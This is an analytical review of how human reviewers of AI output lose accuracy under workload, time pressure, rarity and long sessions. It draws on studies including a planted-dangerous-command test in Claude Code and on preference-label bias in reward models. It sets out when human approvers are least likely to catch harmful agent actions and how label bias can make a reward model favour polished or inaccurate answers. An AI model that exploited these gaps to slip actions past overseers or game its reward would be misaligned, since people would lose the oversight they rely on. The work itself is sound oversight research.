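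This result depends on counting review and repair as one long job. If repairs instead come back later, at unpredictable times, the average wait with AI in the same example falls to about 33 minutes, the same as by hand. A more robust result is that AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if review and expected repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour in the example, the team can keep up by giving at least 61% of them to the AI. At 1.2 per hour, it can't keep up even if it gives the AI every task.

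### What a busy reviewer should skip

The queue also affects how much checking is worthwhile, because an extra minute per output adds much more waiting time when a team is busy, even if it takes the reviewer no more effort. If reviewers at 80% utilisation spend 7 minutes on each output instead of 6, utilisation rises to 93% and the average wait goes from 24 minutes to 98. At 50% utilisation, the same extra minute raises the average wait from 6 minutes to about 10.

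In the checking model, this cost is part of λ, the price of a minute. Bartolucci and Vivo arrive at the same kind of threshold as Lijo. In his notation, a reviewer should look at a draft only if the chance that it contains an error seems higher than

λκ / (c − R).

In the model, the queue then determines λ, the value of a minute of reviewer time. Congestion raises λ, which raises the threshold for checking a draft and leads reviewers to spend less time on the drafts they still check. The shorter reviews bring λ back down until it is in balance with the amount of checking.

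In one example, the number of drafts stays the same but risky ones become more common. Risky drafts take longer to review and lead to more repairs, so the team gets busier, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers therefore skip more of the doubtful drafts as these become more common. A draft that seems 20% likely to be wrong would get a check before the change but not after it.

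Bartolucci and Vivo did not test this on real reviewers. Their argument also depends on reviewers caring about the delay they cause. Someone paid by the hour who can't see the queue has no reason to hurry, while someone whose manager counts finished reviews may hurry even when nothing is waiting. The argument is partly a version of the view that reviewers check only as much as they find worthwhile, with a longer queue making checking less worthwhile. Unlike a tired reviewer, one who skips drafts because of the queue should start checking properly again as soon as it clears, without needing a rest.

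### Time limits and hard outputs

Under a strict time limit, unlike under a high price, the reviewer would check for longer if the rules allowed it. The calculations below apply the checking model to the earlier example and are not from Lijo or from Bartolucci and Vivo. In that example, one output in ten has a defect, the search time κ is 5 minutes, and an escaped defect takes up 590 more minutes than one that the reviewer catches.

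Without a time limit, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes, and 0.85% of outputs still have a defect after review. If the reviewer can spend only 3 minutes on each output, they find 45% of the defects, and the share of outputs that still have one rises to 10% × e^(−3/5), or about 5.5%. A fourth minute would save almost six minutes of later trouble on average, but the reviewer has to move on to the next output.

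The time limit also changes what happens when the AI improves. Without a limit, a better AI leaves the number of escaped defects per output unchanged, because reviewers check less. Reviewers held to three minutes would already check for longer if they could, so they don't cut back. If the defect rate halves to 5%, the escape rate also halves, to 2.7%. The escape rate keeps falling in proportion until the defect rate reaches about 1.5%, when three minutes would be the best checking time even without a limit.

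A manager might introduce such a limit to clear a backlog. If the same team deals with escaped defects, the limit doubles its work, from 18.3 to 36.4 minutes per output. If another department or the customers deal with them, the team's work falls from 13.3 to 3.5 minutes per output, and the limit looks like a success. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will seem to save attention whenever an organisation leaves this kind of later work out of its figures.

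Difficulty has a less obvious effect. The next table keeps everything else the same and raises the search time, with no time limit.

| Search time κ (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of defects found | Escaped defects per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 83% | 17 |
| 22 | 21.7 | 63% | 37 |
| 40 | 15.5 | 32% | 68 |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The best checking time is κ ln(59/κ), where 59 is the defect rate multiplied by the 590 minutes that catching a defect saves. It peaks at about 22 minutes when κ is also about 22, then falls to zero at 59, where looking for a defect costs as much as it can be expected to save. Checking time is therefore a poor guide to how well a review went. A reviewer who takes 16 minutes could be finding 86% of the defects in fairly easy outputs (κ = 8) or 32% in very hard ones (κ = 40). An organisation that moves its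 AI from routine letters to legal analysis might see reviews get shorter because the reviewers have sensibly given up. (If mistakes in the harder work are also more costly, they will give up later.)

Bartolucci and Vivo's detection curve also allows for defects that no amount of review can find. If a fifth of the defects in the first row of the table were undetectable in this way, 28.5 per 1,000 outputs would escape instead of 8.5. More time, pay or sleep would not help the reviewer find the extra 20. Only a more knowledgeable reviewer or a different kind of check could catch them.

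### Time pressure and advice from an AI

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. People could work out the answer from this information alone. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. A second-best answer scored half a point. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

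Some participants saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Two timers created time pressure. One covered the whole session, and the other counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero. There was no penalty for running over the 60 seconds. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any.

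| AI's recommendation | Timers | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | |
| Before own answer | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Before own answer | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

(Another group, who got a random mixture of the three kinds of help, is not in the table.)

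When the recommendation came first, the timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59% and nearly halved the time per puzzle, but the accuracy score fell by only three points. The drop was small because people who relied on the AI more also took more of its good advice. With timers, people who saw the advice before giving their own answers were faster and overrelied more than those who saw it afterwards, but without timers the order made no significant difference.

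They weren't necessarily making a mistake. On these averages, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with timers and 16 without. With timers, they would score about 22 points instead of 12, but they would also follow about seven flawed recommendations instead of fewer than three. That trade-off could be good in a crowded clinic with minor cases, but very bad for someone approving irreversible actions.

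In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the researchers switched a timer on and off every five minutes. When the advice was shown first, overreliance rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer on, which could be chance. But after people had worked with the timer, they kept up much the same pace without it. Practice may explain their speed, though reviewers who learn to skim in a busy week might also keep skimming in a quiet one.

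Time pressure does not always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues discuss earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people who had less time to reconsider their own answer after seeing advice usually relied on the advice less. Perhaps people in a hurry tend to keep the answer already in front of them, which for a reviewer of finished output is the AI's. Extra time can also have a drawback. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer decisions were associated with rejecting more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice.

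Participants who overrelied in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues used a few questions with known answers to identify such people. Tailoring the AI's help to them improved the results.

The alien puzzles were new to everyone and had explanations that were easy to check, so they may be a poor guide to expert work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the estimates made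 with AI, a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the estimates were less accurate and the experts relied more on the AI overall. There were only about 40 reversals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in their frequency.

### Emergency doctors with many patients at once

A time limit on a puzzle only crudely imitates a heavy workload. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) studied real workloads in 76,001 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2017 and 2019. The department's records show, to the second, when each doctor ordered a test or edited a note.

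The researchers measured a doctor's load at a given moment by adding up the complexity of all the other patients the doctor had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. They estimated complexity by predicting how much work each patient would need from what the hospital knew on arrival, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's urgency rating. They could not use the care that patients received, because a busy doctor may give different care. Most of the variation in load came from the number of patients, and only about 14% from how complex they were.

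This comparison would be misleading if busier doctors got sicker patients. But doctors in this department usually took the next patient from a shared list, ordered by urgency and waiting time, and could see only the complaint and the urgency rating beforehand. Patients' other characteristics barely predicted which doctor they got: they explained about 18% of the variation in how many tests patients received, but less than 0.5% of the variation in how readily their doctors usually ordered tests. The match between patients and doctors' current load was similarly close to random. Most of the variation in load came from the unpredictable flow of patients in and out of the department.

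Handel and colleagues then compared each doctor's decisions at busier and quieter times, for patients with the same complaint and urgency. In the busiest fifth of the time, doctors ordered nearly a fifth more of the 25 most common tests than in the quietest fifth, and about a sixth fewer of the rarer, more targeted tests. Medication orders, which take less thought, did not change. The researchers conclude that busy doctors think less about each patient and make up for it with standard tests. Doctors also spent less time on each edit of a patient's notes when they were busy.

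Doctors were also 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than in the lowest. The additional patients were healthier than those they usually admitted, which suggests that doctors who were less sure of a diagnosis chose the cautious option. This finding is less secure than the one about tests because, for admissions, the researchers used the highest load a doctor reached at any point during the visit. A longer visit gives more chances for a high reading, and admitted patients may have had longer visits for other reasons. The analysis adjusts for how late in the shift the doctor saw the patient, but this only partly solves the problem.

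The study is sometimes relevant to fatigue but does not demonstrate it. Load depends on how many patients a doctor has at the time, so a doctor with two patients in the tenth hour of a shift has a lower load than one with eight patients in the second hour. The researchers also held constant the hours since the shift began, the hours until it ended and the load earlier in the shift, leaving the effect of having many patients now. Ninety hard minutes could still tire someone, and the study does not report whether doctors went back to targeted tests as soon as their load fell, which would help to settle whether fatigue played a part. It also cannot separate the effect of having less time per patient from that of having to keep more patients in mind.

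The study's most useful finding for AI review is that skilled people under load replace careful thought with routine checks. A busy programmer might run the standard tests on an AI's code without asking which unusual input would break it. The study gives less reason to expect busy reviewers to become more cautious, because a doctor in doubt can safely admit the patient and hand them to another team, while in many review jobs the quickest way to clear a doubtful case is to approve it. Reviewers who can easily pass cases to a specialist may behave more like the doctors.

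The data also do not show that busy doctors made more mistakes. Load had no detectable effect on whether patients came back within 30 days, and the study was too small to be informative about deaths. Unnecessary tests and admissions are costly, but they correspond to false alarms, while the main worry in AI review is misses. (The researchers also simulated sending each new patient to the least busy doctor.)

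### Twice as much code and no more reversals

If workload limits the quality of review, doubling reviewers' workload should let more defects through. One software company came close to testing this in June 2025, when its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 by the end of the study. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly.

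Reviewers were under more pressure. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many proposed changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

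The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with a fixed supply of attention. Delays also fit the queue model. The slowest tenth of changes took increasingly long during 2025, peaking at about 66 hours or more from start to finish, then got faster in 2026. But changes that received written comments remained slower than before the AI boom. The company had shortened the queue by letting more changes bypass human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster.

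The steady revert share is good evidence that this did no harm only if missed defects often lead to reverts. For that to happen, someone has to notice the defect, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes for unrelated reasons, such as a change of plan, and one escaped defect in ten leads to a revert. If the share of changes with an escaped defect doubles from 1% to 2%, the revert share rises only from 2.1% to 2.2%, which hardly anyone would notice. Also, when there are three times as many changes, a steady share means three times as many reverts.

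Bug fixes are a more sensitive sign of missed defects, but the evidence from them is mixed. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. The extra fixes could be for defects that hurried reviewers missed or for old bugs that developers now had time to address. Some of the increase may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

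The researchers looked for repairs to new code by checking whether developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of completing an AI-written change. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also started new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were simply busier. However, the test misses fixes by anyone else, and even its longer version misses defects that take more than two weeks to surface. The researchers acknowledge that their measures also miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

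That is still evidence against the most alarming version of the workload view. If doubling reviewers' load had let through many serious, obvious defects, reverts and quick repairs should have increased. There are several possible reasons they did not. The AI tools that took over much of the reviewing may have caught the defects. The company may have let only its safer changes skip human review, as it would if it followed Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold. Or the reviews that disappeared may never have caught many defects.

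Reviews have become thinner elsewhere as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may have been spreading the same attention over more code, although AI also tends to write longer changes that need fewer comments per line. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The figures for comments and rounds cover only changes that somebody reviewed,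 and they don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

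## Why reviewers catch fewer errors as a session goes on

People who approve an AI agent's actions seem to get worse at it within a session. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks the user to approve commands before running them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

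Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted. The table gives the overlap. (Anthropic published the 6 and the 800, and the other two cells follow from the totals.)

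| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The comparison measures only the share of unsafe commands blocked, so a guard that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment.

The decline during the session is striking, but it accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those tested early, about 874 would still have approved the dangerous command, compared with the 910 who did.

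Low stakes may explain why even fresh testers did so badly. They had no files of their own to lose, and in the checking model, someone who loses nothing from a missed defect should approve everything without reading it. Some testers may also have read the command without seeing the danger. Anthropic does not report asking similar people to judge the commands with unlimited time, which would have settled whether this happened. The company was also assessing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, although the counts are simple enough to leave little room for interpretation.

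Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command early or late, or whether the vendor randomized its position. If every tester was in one of the two groups, the totals imply that about 300 were in the late group and about 15 of them blocked the command. Chance would almost never produce so large a drop, but if the position was not randomized, the drop could be due to differences between the people in the two groups.

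### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests many of them click through by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither number is good evidence of carelessness, because a 97% approval rate would be correct if 3% of requests were objectionable.

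Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but 3% of its individual permission requests, so they do not approve everything. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a plan describes the whole task, while a permission prompt may show one cryptic command from the middle of it. The gap therefore does not measure how many of the approved commands users should have refused.

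Developers also report being more careful with code than with actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than those who did not. These are volunteers' self-reports, but tiredness alone does not easily explain them, since a tired developer should be careless about both code and actions.

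According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Approval rates therefore leave out many actions that users chose not to review.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. In the study's interpretation, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily growing trust. Any of these could lower the catch rate during a session. The rate could also fall if some reviewers drop out and those who remain catch fewer errors.

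### How learning alone could produce the decline

In Lijo's paper, the reviewer knows the defect rate from the start. The following example, which is not in the paper, uses his formula and figures but assumes that the reviewer has to learn the rate.

The reviewer begins by expecting 10% of items to be defective, with about as much confidence as if they had already seen ten items and found one defect. After n more items, all safe, the believed defect rate is

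q̂ = 1 / (10 + n).

The reviewer then checks for the time that would be best if this belief were true. With a break-even defect rate q† of 0.85%, the chance of catching a defect is

1 − q†/q̂ = 1 − q† (10 + n).

| Safe items seen | Believed defect rate | Checking time (minutes) | Chance of catching a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.3 | 92% |
| 10 | 5% | 8.9 | 83% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 6.1 | 70% |
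| 50 | 1.7% | 3.4 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.4 | 7% |

Each safe item lowers the reviewer's chance of catching the next defect by 0.85 percentage points, and after 108 safe items the reviewer stops checking, without ever getting tired. Fatigue alone, with the belief still at 10%, would produce the same fall over 50 items only if a minute of checking became six times as burdensome.

The example assumes that the reviewer learns for certain that each item was safe. Someone who skims an item and notices nothing has weaker evidence, and should lower their estimate more slowly. Counting every item approved unread as safe would be a mistake, though a natural one when nothing bad follows. The reviewer also treats each item as similar to the last. That may be reasonable for routine letters, but an agent can make 50 harmless requests and then read a web page containing an attacker's instructions, so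 its earlier record is a poor guide to the next request.

Anthropic's testers started from a much lower catch rate than this reviewer, so a smaller change can explain their decline. In the model, the share of defects missed is λκ / [q̂(c − R)], where λ is the burden of a minute of checking. The share the testers missed rose from 83% to 95%, which would take either a 14% rise in λ or a 13% fall in q̂. Because both changes are small, the size of the drop does not favour either fatigue or learning as the explanation.

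Experiments on monitoring machines give some support to the idea that reviewers catch fewer errors as they learn what to expect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several tasks at once while automation handled one of them and sometimes failed. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing failures when the automation's reliability had been constant than when it had varied. Fatigue alone does not explain that difference, which suggests that people's expectations of the machine mattered. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well under both conditions.

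Molloy and Parasuraman later used a design close to Anthropic's, with a single failure per session, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. This happened with a simple monitoring task and with a flight simulation that combined three tasks, but not when people only monitored the simulation's engine display. Those people also saw a long run of normal operation before a late failure. Learning can explain their result if they kept watching because they had nothing else to attend to, which is usually not true of someone using a coding agent.

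### Rare targets are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for an object among distractors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

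Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe report that mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common. Routine clinical work may differ from a test in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

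The effect can be even larger for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the difference may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

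*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large for psychology. Sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies found larger shifts in threshold, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished. The researchers could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Even so, it would take a great many missing results to remove an effect this large.

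This threshold is separate from the decision to stop looking. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare letters. Without any help, people missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 18% of the targets, and they looked at another 14% but still reported that nothing was there. A reviewer could likewise read a dangerous command in full and mistake it for a routine request.

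In Anthropic's experiment, dangerous commands were equally rare for testers who met one early and testers who met one late. Rarity could therefore help explain why the catch rate was low throughout, but it explains the decline only if its effect builds up with experience. That may well happen over about 50 items, since Becker and colleagues began their experiments with 40 or 50 practice trials so that people could adjust to how rare the targets were.

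Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger by about one standard deviation when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some of the studies they discuss, including one on road hazards and another on identifying blood cells, there was no reliable shift without feedback. Someone who approves an agent's commands gets little explicit feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in this kind of work. But if nothing goes wrong all afternoon, the reviewer may take that as confirmation that the approvals were right.

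Learning and the prevalence effect overlap, because in both cases experience changes what people expect. They differ in how much people would respond to being told the true rate. The reviewer in the worked example would adopt a credible figure at once. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the prevalence effect may come from implicit learning rather than a deliberate strategy. If so, telling people the true rate would help less. Their evidence is indirect, and they also cite work in which small changes to the initial instructions made a large difference to people who got no feedback.

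### Tired testers or different testers

Fatigue is the most familiar explanation, and the testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement. Studies of airport security screeners, who also judge one item after another, only partly support this explanation. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), professional screeners inspected simulated X-ray images for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and others worked straight through. Neither group's performance declined, and the breaks reduced distress but did not improve detection.

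*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed screeners at an international airport for four months. The 22 in the main group worked for up to an hour at a time. They inspected images faster as a session went on, but their detection of threats declined only when their workload was high. The airport measured detection by adding pictures of weapons and other threats to real images of bags, and told screeners immediately afterwards that the threat was artificial. These pictures may also have kept screeners from concluding that threats almost never occur. The screeners could stop when they felt tired, which would hide some fatigue. Anthropic's testers had no known threats mixed into their work. Anthropic does not report how long they had been working by the fiftieth prompt, and fatigue is much more plausible after four hours than after 40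 minutes.

The catch rate could also fall without any tester getting worse. Only testers whose sessions ran past 50 prompts could meet a dangerous command that late. Testers who click through quickly may see more prompts than those who read each one, so the late group may have had a higher share of careless testers. Suppose careful testers block the dangerous command 60% of the time and careless ones 2% of the time, whenever it appears. If 26% of the early group and 5% of the late group are careful, the catch rates are about 17% and 5%, matching those Anthropic reported.

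A long session with few refusals could come from a developer who keeps control in another way, such as by interrupting the agent. Nobody has published the figures needed to rule this out, and developers seem to differ a great deal. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied more from person to person than from one kind of work to another. They also cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but interrupted the agent more often too.

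### Telling the explanations apart

The table gives the change that each explanation predicts late in a session.

| Explanation | Rest break | Bonus for catching defects | Planted errors, pointed out afterwards | Stating the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Catch rate recovers | Recovers at least partly | Brief improvement for all kinds of error, if the interruption rouses people | Little change |
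| Learning that prompts are safe | Little change | Catch rate rises and the decline shrinks | Recovers, mainly for the kinds of error planted | Decline largely disappears |
| Prevalence effect | Little change | Effect of rarity shrinks | Recovers, mainly for the kinds of error planted | Little change if the threshold follows experience |
| Different people in short and long sessions | Gap remains | Everyone may improve, but a gap can remain | Everyone may improve, but a gap can remain | Everyone may change, but a gap can remain |

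A bonus is again the least useful way to identify the cause. In the worked example, the catch rate falls from 92% to 49% during the session. When the loss from an escaped defect is doubled, it falls from 96% to 75% instead. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) that bonuses also help with rare targets.

Telling reviewers the true error rate does not always improve their reviews. If the reviewer in the example knows from the start that 2% of items are defective, the catch rate is 58% throughout, which is above the 49% reached after 50 safe items but far below the original 92%. If reviewers catch fewer errors because they learn that defects are rare, telling them the true rate at the start should keep the catch rate steady, even if it is low. Lijo's AI reviewer checked much less after he understated the error rate, so a belief about the rate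 can reduce checking without any fatigue, at least in an AI model.

Planting errors can help show whether reviewers' expectations have changed or their general alertness has. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare letters, T and O, and added extra trials containing only one of them. People got better at finding that letter but not the other. In another experiment, extra trials improved detection even when participants weren't told about their mistakes, apparently because the extra trials made the target seem more common. If planting dangerous deletions made reviewers better at stopping deletions but not password leaks, that would count against the idea that the planted errors had simply made them more alert.

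An experiment to separate all four explanations would give everyone the same number of prompts. Researchers would decide at random, before the session, whether the dangerous command came fifth or eightieth, and would count anyone who left early. If the decline came only from differences between people, it would disappear. A separate group would also need to judge the commands at their own pace, to show how many people could recognise the danger at all.

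An experiment could separate fatigue from learning by having some participants spend the first hour approving safe prompts while others do equally tiring programming with no prompts. Both groups would then face a dangerous command. If fatigue is the cause, both groups should do worse than people who have just arrived. If learning or the prevalence effect is the cause, only the group that approved prompts should do worse. Telling half of each group the true rate of dangerous commands would help distinguish deliberately saving effort from a shift in the threshold for flagging a command based on experience. Including some safe commands that look alarming would let the researchers count false alarms, and reading times would indicate whether people had stopped looking or had looked and approved anyway.

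Participants should also lose money when a dangerous command gets through. Otherwise, approving everything may be their best choice. With one dangerous command per person, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery from 5% to 17%. Detecting a recovery half that size would take about 320 people per group.

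## Whether tired or hurried labels average out in training

Developers train models on large numbers of preference labels, so one wrong label has almost no effect, whereas one wrong approval can delete a folder. Random mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers mostly cancel out, but collecting more labels doesn't cancel out mistakes that lean in one direction.

### From choices to scores

Developers commonly use preference labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the AI to produce answers that score highly. To turn choices into scores, they usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap Δ between their scores:

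P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

With a gap of 0, both choices are equally likely. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training infers the gap from reviewers' choices. If they prefer A in a share p of comparisons, the learned gap is ln[p / (1 − p)].

To represent care, researchers multiply the gap by a consistency parameter β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

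A reviewer with β = 1 follows the scores as above, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. Choices depend only on the product βΔ, so a careless reviewer comparing very different answers can produce the same pattern of choices as a careful reviewer comparing similar ones.

Some inconsistency is normal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same pairs of answers twice preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

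### Guessing and favouring appearances

Suppose the true gap in score between two answers is 1, so careful reviewers prefer the better answer 73% of the time. If they guess on 30% of items, the rate falls to 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50%, or 66%, and the learned gap falls to 0.67, so the better answer still scores higher. Developers need a little over twice as many labels to establish which answer is better, but the majority of 25 labels would still be right about 95% of the time.

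Suppose hurried reviewers pick whichever answer looks more polished on the same 30% of items. The table gives the learned gap in each case. A negative gap means the worse answer scores higher.

| True gap | Reviewers guess on 30% of items | They pick the polished answer on 30%, and it is worse | They pick the polished answer on 30%, and it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.26 | 1.02 |
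| 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 3.37 |

If reviewers simply pick the more polished answer on 40% of items, an answer that is better by a true gap of 1 but less polished wins only 44% of its comparisons. The majority of 25 labels is then wrong about 73% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 labels is almost always wrong. The same arithmetic applies if hurried reviewers favour answers that are quick to read, and training would then reward brevity over thoroughness.

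People seem to rely on appearances. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had annotators compare pieces of legal work of differing quality, then regenerated the weaker piece in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer. It estimated that about 66% of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. However, length can be part of quality in legal writing, and regenerating a text may change more than its length. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. Neither source shows that tiredness or hurry strengthens these habits.

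### When care falls only on the hard items

Reviewers may judge short, easy comparisons carefully but rush long or difficult ones. The measured gaps between better and worse answers then shrink more on the long or difficult comparisons, which can do more damage than it first appears.

Suppose an answer's true score includes 1 point for being clear and 1.5 points for being accurate. Anyone can see whether an answer is clear, so reviewers judge clarity with full care and the reward model learns the right value, 1. Judging accuracy requires looking things up, and reviewers' consistency β falls to 0.5 when they do it. They prefer the accurate answer 68% of the time instead of 82%, so the reward model learns a value of only 0.75 for accuracy. An accurate but unclear answer should score 0.5 points higher than a clear but inaccurate one. If the reward model adds up the values it learned from the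 two kinds of comparison, it instead scores the inaccurate answer 0.25 points higher. This error occurs even though no reviewer was biased towards clarity, and more labels of the same kind would not correct it.

Some evidence suggests that people pay uneven attention within an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. The 300 participants tended to skip the later parts of answers. That may be sensible when one answer is clearly worse from the start, but it makes a mistake in the last paragraph easier to miss. Participants re-read something in about half the comparisons, most often the answer they ended up choosing. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between participants, and long reading times with lower agreement. Each person judged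 only ten pairs, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue.

### Could a reviewer's state bias the labels?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stress and distress could push many reviewers' preferences in the same direction. Suppose a share f of labels comes from reviewers in an altered state, which changes their chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall preference rate then moves by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the rate moves by 3 points. A move from 50% to 53% shifts the learned gap by 0.12.

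That is small for one pair, but its effect can grow in the next stage of training, where developers usually penalise the AI for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, a change of 0.12 in the gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/η), where η is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

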